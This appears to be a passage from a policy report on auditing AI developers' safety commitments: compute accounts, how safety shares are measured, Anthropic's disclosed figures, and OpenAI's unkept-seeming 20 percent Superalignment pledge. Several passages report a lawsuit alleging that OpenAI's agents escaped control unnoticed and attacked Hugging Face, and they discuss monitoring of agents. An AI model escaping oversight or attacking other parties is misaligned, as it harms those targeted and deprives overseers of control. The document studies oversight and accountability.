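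Some critics think developers already keep their legal obligations modest. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, who accuses Anthropic of creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei replied to his criticisms by pointing to the company's support for SB 53, among other things.

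SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. Harrow's finance analyst would probably fall outside this group because she checks spending rather than safety risks, so she might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

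Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and comply with a similar framework, which must include their internal governance practices. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower section of its own. Neither state requires an independent audit, so an official who suspects that a compute figure is false has to find other evidence.

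Financial filings could expose developers to larger claims, because investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus and their losses may be far larger than $1 million. But the statement has to be *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An investor might welcome the diversion of chips reserved for safety to a profitable product, so a court could find that a false safety share was not material, even if it mattered to other people. That is a good argument for putting the duty in safety law and raising the fines there.

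California does not appear to have announced a fine under SB 53 yet. Its main action over a developer's internal safeguards is the suit it brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the caption of the complaint cites older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these sessions under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

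Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can use court rules to demand internal documents, which none of OpenAI's assessors can do. The lawyers can then compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with its own records, though only after the harm has happened.

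### Cost, secrecy and consent

A level 2 audit would cost a large developer very little. A $1 million audit is less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's 2025 operating spending. Staff time is a bigger burden, as it is with internal audits, but a compute audit should need less of it because most of the evidence is already in the job log.

Companies have better grounds to worry about secrecy. They fear that evaluators will pass what they learn to a competitor, and one proposal in the negotiations was to have company employees watch the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. To check a promise about resources, the auditors could read the whole log there and publish only the total, the share that went to safety and the error rate. A rival would learn something from those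 numbers, but far less than from the technical details that Anthropic redacted from METR's study.

The shortage of people who know both auditing and AI affects outside checks too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days in total at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation schemes, but these will take time to produce more auditors. In the meantime, accountants could recalculate compute totals while AI specialists judge which jobs were really safety work.

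The dependence on company consent is harder to fix. Developers choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may see. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, warned in the Los Angeles Times that even outside evaluators can come under undue pressure when companies hire them. Standard contracts, cooling-off periods between jobs, and payment from someone other than the company would help. But a developer could still refuse those terms unless a law required it to accept them. Such a law might also face opposition in Washington, where President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state regulation of AI.

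Even compulsory audits can turn into box-ticking. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and a public body to oversee them, as already happens with the accountants who audit listed US companies. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. She would rather have outsiders investigate the risks directly and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

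Her criticism applies to a claim such as "our safeguards are adequate", but much less to a promise of 10 percent of this year's research compute, because an auditor can check whether the company kept it. It is therefore sensible to begin compulsory audits with resource promises. The danger is that companies will then let auditors check their chip-hours but resist the harder investigations that Cotra wants.

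## Whether spending on safety can be measured

An auditor can check a promise to set aside 10 percent of research compute for safety only if the company knows what its compute was used for. Software can record how long every chip ran, but people have to judge the purpose of each job. Two honest people can therefore calculate quite different safety shares from the same records.

### Building a compute account

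A *compute account* is a record of every job run on a company's chips, with its owner, size and purpose. Dean and Larsen explained in November 2026 how a developer could build one. They want it mainly to enforce a limit on capability research, but a company could use the same records to check a safety promise. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

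The company begins by logging its jobs, which fall into four types: research, serving customers, internal use of its models, and monitoring. Each entry gives the chip type, the time and the number of chip-hours. A research entry also names the owner, the code and the datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. If an agent started the job, the entry links back to that agent. Agents now launch so much of the work that someone reading the log must be able to trace an agent's experiment to a project. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

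When a customer uses a model, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of that text is later used in training. It also includes the conversation, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will keep no data. For customers with that agreement, an auditor can see how much compute they used but not what they used it for.

The next step is to convert different chips to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI uses. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) points out that compute can be measured by operations per second, by memory or by the connections between devices. These measures can give different results, because a chip that calculates twice as fast as an older one but has the same memory may be twice as good for one job and hardly better for another.

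Converting hours on different chips to a common unit can greatly change safety's measured share of computing. Harrow, the invented developer, recorded 11 million chip-hours of safety work out of 160 million, or 7 percent. If its safety teams used old chips and everyone else used new ones that do twice as much work per hour, safety received 11 million out of 309 million old-chip hours, or under 4 percent. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios so that readers could at least redo this calculation.

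Someone then has to classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen suggest that AI systems and people share this task, and they count work with any capability benefit as capability research. That includes experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models internally to help with any of these. They admit that capability research is hard to define precisely, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute labelled as something else. That may be true of a limit on capability research. A company that has promised 10 percent to safety needs a more exact definition, because a dispute over 2 percent can decide whether it kept its promise.

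The job log doesn't record idle time, so the company has to estimate it. It can do this by subtracting the logged hours from the hours all its chips could have run. Idle chips include spares, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. The estimate will also include any jobs the log missed, so an unusually large idle share is worth investigating.

An outside auditor then verifies the split, and the company publishes it with its methods, its error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor has to check both that the compute it can see follows the claimed split and that the company is not using other compute it cannot see.

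Outsiders can help a little with the second part. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers use, including what they rent from cloud companies. But its estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 could be off by nearly 30 percent in either direction, so a hidden cluster with 5 percent of the company's chips would not show up. Cloud bills are a much better check. Cloud companies can also see whether a job is training a model or running one, according to research that Gan cites. He adds that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and a cloud bill won't show which is which.

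### Several safety shares from one disclosure

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an example of what a developer might publish.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen describe the 2 percent as part of customer use, but the figures add up to 100 only if it is added to the 19 percent. An image on their site puts capability research at 66 percent in the same example, presumably because that figure includes the 2 percent.

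If all the "other research" is safety work, a press officer, a critic and an auditor could each quote a different safety share without making an error.

| What counts as safety | Measured against | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | Research compute (64 + 4) | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | Active compute (everything except idle) | 8.6% |

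The highest figure is more than twice the lowest. A company that promised 5 percent would have kept its promise on three of the four measures.

The supposition may also be wrong, because Dean and Larsen designed their categories to separate capability research from everything else. "Other research" can therefore include product work that makes no model safer, while safety research that also improves capabilities is included in the 64 percent. The 4 percent could be too high or too low as a measure of safety research.

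The share of research compute that goes to safety also rises when capability research is cut. In a second example, Dean and Larsen cut capability research to 19 percent of all compute and give most of the freed compute to customers. Other research, which includes safety, grows from 4 to 11 percent of all compute, and its share of research compute rises from about 6 percent to 37 percent. If it had stayed at 4 percent of all compute, its share of research compute would still have risen to 17 percent, although the safety teams had received no more chips. A rising share can therefore reflect more safety work, less capability research, or both. Publishing chip-hours along with the percentage is the simplest way to show which happened.

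### Money and staff time

A company that promises a safety budget or a number of safety staff has to keep similar records. The equivalent of the job log is *cost codes*, labels that staff attach to each invoice and each hour of work to show which project it was for. The finance department then adds up the spending and hours under each code. As with chips, this works only if the company created a code for safety before it spent the money.

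Harrow spends $320 million on 160 million chip-hours of research compute, at $2 each. It also employs 400 researchers and engineers at an average cost of $500,000, which adds $200 million. The safety teams have 60 of those people, who cost $30 million, and use 11 million of the chip-hours, which cost $22 million. So safety has 15 percent of the staff, 7 percent of the compute and 10 percent of the money. Harrow could say it devotes 15 percent of its research effort to safety, and its critics could say 7 percent.

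Salaries are harder to classify than chip-hours because people divide their time. If 20 of the 60 safety staff spend half their week helping product teams, $5 million of the safety salaries pays for product work, and safety's share of the money falls to 9 percent. Computers log jobs as they run, but researchers who fill in timesheets on Friday have to remember what they did on Tuesday, and may not know how to label a meeting about both a safety test and a launch date.

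Overhead is even harder to allocate. Suppose Harrow spends another $100 million on offices, lawyers and recruiters for its research teams. If it allocates this by headcount, safety takes on 15 percent of the overhead and makes up 10.8 percent of the enlarged budget. If it allocates by compute use, those figures fall to 7 percent and 9.5 percent. Both methods are reasonable, but if Harrow promised to spend 10 percent of its research budget on safety, it kept that promise only under the first, so whoever chooses the method can determine the result.

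A company can count only direct costs towards its safety spending commitment, meaning the cost of staff and chips used for safety work, and leave out shared costs. The figure is less complete, but the company has less room to adjust it afterwards.

### Anthropic's published shares

Real figures are scarce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, dated 17 September, is the source of the 6 percent of AI research compute and the 12 percent of the AI-led part, both for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. It also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents.

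Safety work here includes alignment research (making models behave as intended), interpretability (studying what happens inside them) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Where compute served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Business Today adds that the company calls both figures conservative estimates.

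Safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research was twice its 6 percent share of all research compute, so its share of the rest must have been below 6 percent. If AI-led work used a quarter of all research compute, for example, the safety share of the rest would have been 4 percent. AI-led work could not have used much more than half of research compute, because its safety work alone would then have exceeded the 6 percent total. The gap may exist because Anthropic's safety teams hand more of their experiments to agents than other teams do, or because the biggest training runs, which need many chips and contain little safety work, count as led by people.

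Some news outlets misreported the figures. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This presented two separate measurements as a range, described safety research as monitoring, and replaced research compute with computing resources in general. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported the 6 percent correctly but took the 12 percent to be AI-driven work's share of research compute, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety. Reuters, Mint, Infobae and Business Today all interpret the figures as this report does. If reporters who follow the industry can lose track within a day of what a percentage is a share of, a company that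 wanted to mislead people could do so without falsifying anything.

The bigger limitation is that Anthropic measured only one week. Research compute varies over time, because a large training run can occupy a big part of a company's chips for weeks and then stop. For example, a developer might use 6 units of compute a week for safety and 94 for other research. If it then starts a training run on 50 units that had been serving customers, safety falls from 6 percent of research compute to 4 percent until the run ends, even though it still uses 6 units. A quarterly average would smooth out much of this variation and make it harder to choose a flattering week. Anthropic says it will publish its metrics regularly, according to Mint, and its September post said the outside evaluators it planned to embed would monitor them.

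Infobae reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models and sometimes depends more on people. Harrow's safety teams fit this pattern, with 15 percent of the staff and 7 percent of the chips. This is a good reason to publish staff numbers as well as compute figures. It would explain a falling share of compute only if safety research had come to need fewer chips relative to everything else.

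### Work with more than one purpose

Under Anthropic's rule, a project that is equally about safety and capability counts as capability research. Presumably a project that is mainly about safety still counts as safety research, even if it also makes the model somewhat more capable. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the same project would count as capability research.

Harrow's logs contained 15 million chip-hours that someone might call safety work. Suppose they consisted of four projects.

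| Project | Million chip-hours | Dean and Larsen's rule | Anthropic's rule | Most generous rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research with no other use | 5 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Training models to follow instructions reliably, mainly for safety | 3 | Capability | Safety | Safety |
| Tests for dangerous abilities that also guide the next model | 4 | Capability | Capability | Safety |
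| A content filter that a large customer wanted | 3 | Other | Other | Safety |
| Safety share of 160 million research chip-hours | | 3% | 5% | 9% |

The choice of rule alone triples the result, since every column uses the same log and everyone agrees what the projects were. Comparing Anthropic's 6 percent with another company's figure would be a mistake without knowing how that company treats projects like the second and third.

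In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend a strict definition that holds up even when companies reframe their work to avoid the capability label, and that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply. The simplest such definition would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but they reject it, partly because it would leave companies no compute for safety. They still accept a bias towards overcounting, since wrongly labelling harmless work as capability research is a much smaller error for their purpose than missing work that does improve capabilities. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to show exactly which work will end up improving capabilities.

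A strict rule gives staff a reason to avoid useful projects when it is applied to a safety promise. A Harrow researcher who finds a training method that makes models both more honest and more capable could not count that work toward the safety total. Her manager, who has to reach 10 percent, might prefer a project that does not improve capabilities at all. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which makes sense for a limit on capability research but would leave out much safety work.

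A company could avoid choosing by reporting mixed work separately. Harrow would publish 5 million chip-hours for safety alone, 7 million for work that serves both purposes, and 148 million for everything else. Readers could then take the first figure or add the second, depending on how strict a rule they prefer. Harrow would still have to decide what belongs in the mixed category, but moving a project into it would change the headline figure less than moving it from capability to safety.

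Product moderation can be hard to separate from safety work, because the filter that stops a chatbot swearing at a bank's customers may be the same software, with different settings, as the one that blocks instructions for making a pathogen. Dean and Larsen give safeguard classifiers their own line, which keeps them out of the research figures but doesn't show how much of the 4 percent guards against serious harm. One useful test is whether the company would have run the filter if the only danger were losing the customer. It would have run the bank's filter for that reason alone, so that filter is a cost of selling the product.

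Security spending also serves both safety and commercial purposes. Protecting model weights prevents criminals from running the model without safeguards, but it also protects the developer's most valuable trade secret. A company with no interest in safety would still pay for most of this. A safety budget should arguably include only the extra protection that commercial interest would not justify, but invoices don't list that amount separately. Most security spending also goes on people and equipment and uses few chip-hours, so it barely appears in a compute account. A company that made security its main safety effort could therefore look negligent when measured by compute, even if its safety budget looked generous.

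### Monitoring as safety spending

How monitoring is classified is likely to matter at least as much as any other classification decision. In August 2026, OpenAI reported an overhead of roughly 20 percent for its monitoring, which, according to Constantin, it does not intend to bill to customers. That figure is not a share of the company's total compute, and converting it into one requires knowing how much of OpenAI's work the system covers.

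Dean and Larsen's example shows how much the measured share of safety spending could depend on whether monitoring counts as safety work. Suppose the developer in that example monitored all of its capability research with the same compute overhead. For every 100 units of compute it used before, it would now need another 12.8. If it counted these as safety work along with its existing 4 units of safety research, safety would rise from 4 percent of all compute to about 15 percent, and from about 6 percent of research compute to 21 percent. The developer could then announce that a fifth of its research compute went to safety, even though it had run no additional safety experiments.

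Monitoring also grows with the work it monitors. If a developer did only capability research and used 20 units of compute to monitor every 100 units of research, 17 percent of its compute would count as safety. If it doubled its capability research, its safety compute would double too. A promise that counts monitoring as safety therefore does little to protect safety research from a company that wants to grow quickly.

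But monitoring does reduce risk, perhaps by more than many experiments do, and a rule that did not count it would discourage companies from paying for it. Counting it as capability research under a limit would be worse, since a company could then gain compute for training by monitoring its agents less closely. It is more sensible to count monitoring separately. Dean and Larsen's log would make this fairly easy, because each monitoring entry links to the work it checks, so an auditor could calculate the overhead directly.

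It is unclear whether Anthropic counts these costs as safety spending. According to Mint, one system checks every action its agents take before it happens, and a second reviews their activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The first system analysed more than a billion decisions in August, which must have used some compute. Infobae's examples of safety work do not include monitoring. If Anthropic left monitoring out and OpenAI counted it, the two companies' safety shares could differ widely even if their programmes were identical.

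Pauses are also hard to account for. Constantin reports that while OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August, it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. An automatic classifier might well label those jobs capability research because they trained models, even though OpenAI ran them for safety reasons. If the chips for the postponed run had sat unused, a compute account would have shown them as idle capacity. Such an account has no entry for the cost of waiting, which may be one of the largest amounts a developer ever pays for safety.

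### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish audited accounts, so a stock market listing might be expected to settle some of this. Anthropic filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus, on 26 October. An earlier draft had already reached reporters. Nearly a third of that draft, which ran to roughly 300 pages, described risks, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*

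The accounts are much less help with safety spending. An investor cannot calculate safety's share from the main expense categories, which do not separate safety research from other research. The accounts do provide a total for compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. This is consistent with the Wall Street Journal's account of the draft, quoted on the blog thezvi, in which compute spending for those six months exceeded the total for 2025.

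Press accounts differ more on future spending. Reuters' story on the draft, which The Business Times carried, mentions more than $500 billion in commitments. Using the public filing, The New York Times counted agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. At the higher figure, one percentage point of Anthropic's compute would be worth about $8 billion over the decade, so a small change in the definition of safety work could reclassify billions of dollars.

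The accounts also show how much compute spending does not go to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that this share was at least 73 percent at Anthropic, and Gan gives the same figure for one frontier lab in 2026. For the first half of the year, the amount is at least $6.5 billion. It includes spending on free users, internal use and safety work, so it would be wrong to read it as spending on capability research.

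Safety compute can be roughly estimated in dollars. The 66 percent that went to training, research and internal use comes to $5.9 billion for the half-year. If 6 percent of that went to safety, as in the July week, Anthropic spent about $350 million on safety compute in those six months, or about 2 percent of its revenue. This estimate excludes salaries, and the true compute figure could easily be much lower or higher because the two percentages may differ in period or scope.

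Chips are evidently not perfectly interchangeable. Gan cites a warning in the filing that if Anthropic's needs change, it may be left with leased infrastructure that suits them poorly. Even if Anthropic's compute is a single shared pool, and the company could move chips to safety work whenever it chose, a safety team could receive its full share of computing hours on machines that are wrong for its experiments.

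In thezvi's close reading, the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make it sound like a normal company. According to The Indian Express, the filing does mention that Anthropic made one such sacrifice by delaying the training of a powerful new model over security concerns. Like OpenAI's pause, the delay would not appear in the accounts as safety spending, however much revenue it cost.

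### Mislabelled work and the margin of error

Everything so far assumes that people classify jobs honestly. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would work under strong pressure to cheat, and they expect a slowdown to create such pressure. Two of their main worries are compute used outside a company's own logged systems and capability research labelled as something else. Both can happen without anyone deciding to deceive. A team that has to label its jobs every fortnight, and knows which label its managers prefer, will tend to choose that label in unclear cases. Dean and Larsen want each report to state that the company is doing neither of these things, which would force someone senior to ask whether it is.

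Automatic classification removes some of this temptation but introduces other errors. A model that reads a job's code and description can be misled by a description written to sound like safety research. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. People have to check a sample of the labels, preferably from outside the teams concerned.

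The 30 random project descriptions that Dean and Larsen want in each report would catch large errors fairly well, especially because bigger projects would be more likely to appear. Suppose mislabelled jobs make up 10 percent of the compute that the company did not count as capability research. The chance that all 30 draws miss them is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If they make up only 2 percent, the chance rises to 55 percent. But reports would come every two weeks, and if the mislabelling continued, the chance that six in a row missed it would be under 3 percent. The weakness is that the company writes the descriptions, so a reader can object to a mislabelled project only if its description reveals the error.

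Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could hold error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure to cheat. How useful that would be depends on what the 6 percent is measured against. If it means 6 percent of the reported figure, a reported safety share of 4 percent would lie between about 3.8 and 4.2 percent, which is accurate enough for almost any promise. If it means six percentage points of all compute, the same share could be anything from zero to 10 percent, and the audit would be nearly worthless for checking it. A promise of 25 percent would still be worth auditing, because a company that reported 25 percent would have delivered at least 19.

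An ordinary safety promise should also attract less cheating than the limit Dean and Larsen have in mind. A developer may gain months on its rivals by exceeding a limit on capability research, but exaggerating its safety share by two percentage points gains it only some good publicity, and it might have avoided the need to exaggerate by promising less. For an ordinary promise, a complete log, a definition fixed in advance and a sample checked by outsiders would probably be enough to distinguish a safety share of 10 percent from 5 percent, but not reliably from 9 percent. A company that wants credit for keeping its promise would therefore do well to aim a little above it.

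## Whether companies have kept their resource and schedule commitments

OpenAI made the best-known safety promise in July 2023, when it committed 20 percent of its compute to safety work. People who worked on the project later put their share at 1 or 2 percent. An audit that can tell a 10 percent safety share from 5 percent would have been precise enough to check this promise. OpenAI insisted in 2024 that it was keeping the promise. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI did not explain how it would calculate the 20 percent.

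### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the promise when it announced Superalignment, a team that was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the promise in two ways. In the first, OpenAI introduces the team and dedicates 20 percent of the compute it has "secured to date" to "this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. In the second, OpenAI dedicates the compute over four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It calls the team its main research bet but expects many other teams to contribute.

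OpenAI also described the team's work as an addition to what it was already doing to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

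Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, described the shortage based on accounts from six anonymous people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a quarterly budget, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. The sources said the team's budget never came close to 20 percent and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

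The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Their account would mean that the team suffered mainly because it lost the one person with enough influence to secure chips. The other source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would mean that even a team led by the chief scientist could not get what the company had publicly promised.

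That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI answered that it was still doing so, and that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not just to one team. The 2023 wording partly supports this, since OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute. But in its answer OpenAI also broadened the pledge from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. AI safety includes work such as filters that stop today's chatbots from explaining how to make a weapon, which OpenAI had treated as separate in 2023.

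In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the reporters that it had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If so, a share counted in chip-hours would overstate what the team received. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance to the senators.

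The announcement, the end of the team, Leike's posts and OpenAI's reply to the senators are on record, but the refused requests, the 1 to 2 percent figure and Murati's remark are allegations. Kahn's six sources and the magazine's four may overlap, so there may be fewer than ten in total. The sources also knew much more about one team's compute than about safety work elsewhere in the company. Their anonymity is understandable, because OpenAI at the time required departing employees to sign an agreement that put their equity at risk if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced that clause and was changing it.

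The two reports agree on the size of the shortfall. OpenAI answered the senators without saying how much compute it had delivered. The team almost certainly received far less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute while it existed, but it is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise as worded.

### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. These schedules differ more than they appear to, because a developer's compute grows so quickly.

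Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute in the first year after its promise, then 300, 900 and 2,700 in the next three years, for a total of 4,000 units.

| Reading of "20 percent" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the first year's capacity, held for four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
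| A fifth of the first year's compute, used once and spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the first year's compute, used once and mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

The top row is 40 times the size of the bottom two. The words "secured to date" rule it out, although it is probably what most people imagined when they heard "20 percent". The second and third rows differ because "compute" can mean a set of chips or the work those chips do. A team that holds a fifth of the chips for four years gets four times as much computation as one that receives a fifth of a single year's work.

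A team that received 1 or 2 percent in its first year could fairly complain under every row except the last. Under the last row, OpenAI would have until July 2027 to deliver the compute, and could give it to other teams now that this one no longer exists.

OpenAI has grown even faster than in the example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity was equivalent to 103,000 H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 21,000 chips. OpenAI's whole 2025 fleet could do a year of those chips' work in four and a half days, and four years of it in about 18 days. The amount pledged may be larger, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

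OpenAI may well have kept its promise by now under one of the narrower readings, perhaps without trying. A company that grows this fast can meet a fixed pledge with a smaller share of its resources each year it waits. But the safety team goes without the compute in the years when it would have been most useful. This loss could be serious if, as in Gan's model, safety knowledge protects for longer the earlier a lab gains it.

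OpenAI could show whether it kept its commitment by disclosing three numbers: the compute it had secured on 5 July 2023, the chip-hours it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and the chip-hours it has used for other safety work. The quarterly budgets, the flex requests and the decisions on those requests would also show whether the team asked for compute it could have used. If the team had asked for very little, a low share would be weaker evidence against OpenAI, but Kahn's sources say it asked repeatedly.

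Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's resignation by saying they wanted to put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. This change may have been sensible, but it doesn't explain what happened to the compute OpenAI had promised for the original plan.

### Scoring many promises at once

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, August 2025) examines 16 companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. It breaks the commitments down into 30 indicators and scores each company on its public disclosures.

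The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. But the White House commitments did not specify any amount of compute or money, so the study could not have detected a shortfall like the one that Leike's Superalignment team described.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Companies have good reason to keep their defences secret from attackers. Because the study assessed public behaviour, a company that protected its weights but didn't disclose how could still score zero. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

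The scores are best understood as upper limits on what the public can confirm. A company that earns half the available points might have kept nearly all its promises but published little about them. Or it might have published impressive policies that staff ignore, in which case its score is too high.

The outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, who rely on judgement as well as disclosure, criticised weakened commitments. A score that measures only compliance can miss this problem. Suppose Harrow, the invented developer that promised safety work 10 percent of its research compute and delivered 7, lowers its promise to 5 percent the following year and delivers 6. Harrow has now kept its promise, even though safety work gets a smaller share of its research compute than before. Reviewers who compare the two promises can lower Harrow's score for this.

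The reviewers also depend mainly on public evidence. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues could have read OpenAI's flex requests. Good marks from either are decent evidence that a company publishes policies and reports, but much weaker evidence that its safety teams get the resources they need.

### Dated promises

Outsiders can check a deadline more easily than a budget if they know what the company promised to deliver. The safety frameworks that developers promised in Seoul are a fairly good test because many companies had the same deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. Sixteen companies made the commitment originally, and four joined later. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, which suggests that a majority of the twenty companies complied, but as many as eight may have had nothing comparable to score.

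Elon Musk's xAI, also among the twelve, published a draft in time for the February summit and planned to release a revised version within three months. The revised version appeared in August 2025, about three months late. Whether xAI met the February deadline depends on whether a draft counts as a framework.

Anthropic tied one of its commitments to an event instead of a date. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force did not contain the promised definition.

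Anthropic's spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and that these were still missing.

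Anthropic followed its May 2025 policy but had not done what it promised in September 2023. Whether it broke a commitment depends on whether a company can release itself from a promise by revising it. Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its list of past versions, but the list itself did not mention that the promise had been removed. A reader who had relied on the 2023 wording would have had to compare the documents line by line. An internal monitor could prevent this confusion by keeping a register of every promise that records whether and when the company kept, missed, changed or withdrew it. Withdrawn promises would stay on the register. Anthropic's dated record of changes to its roadmap is closer to such a register than its list of past versions is.

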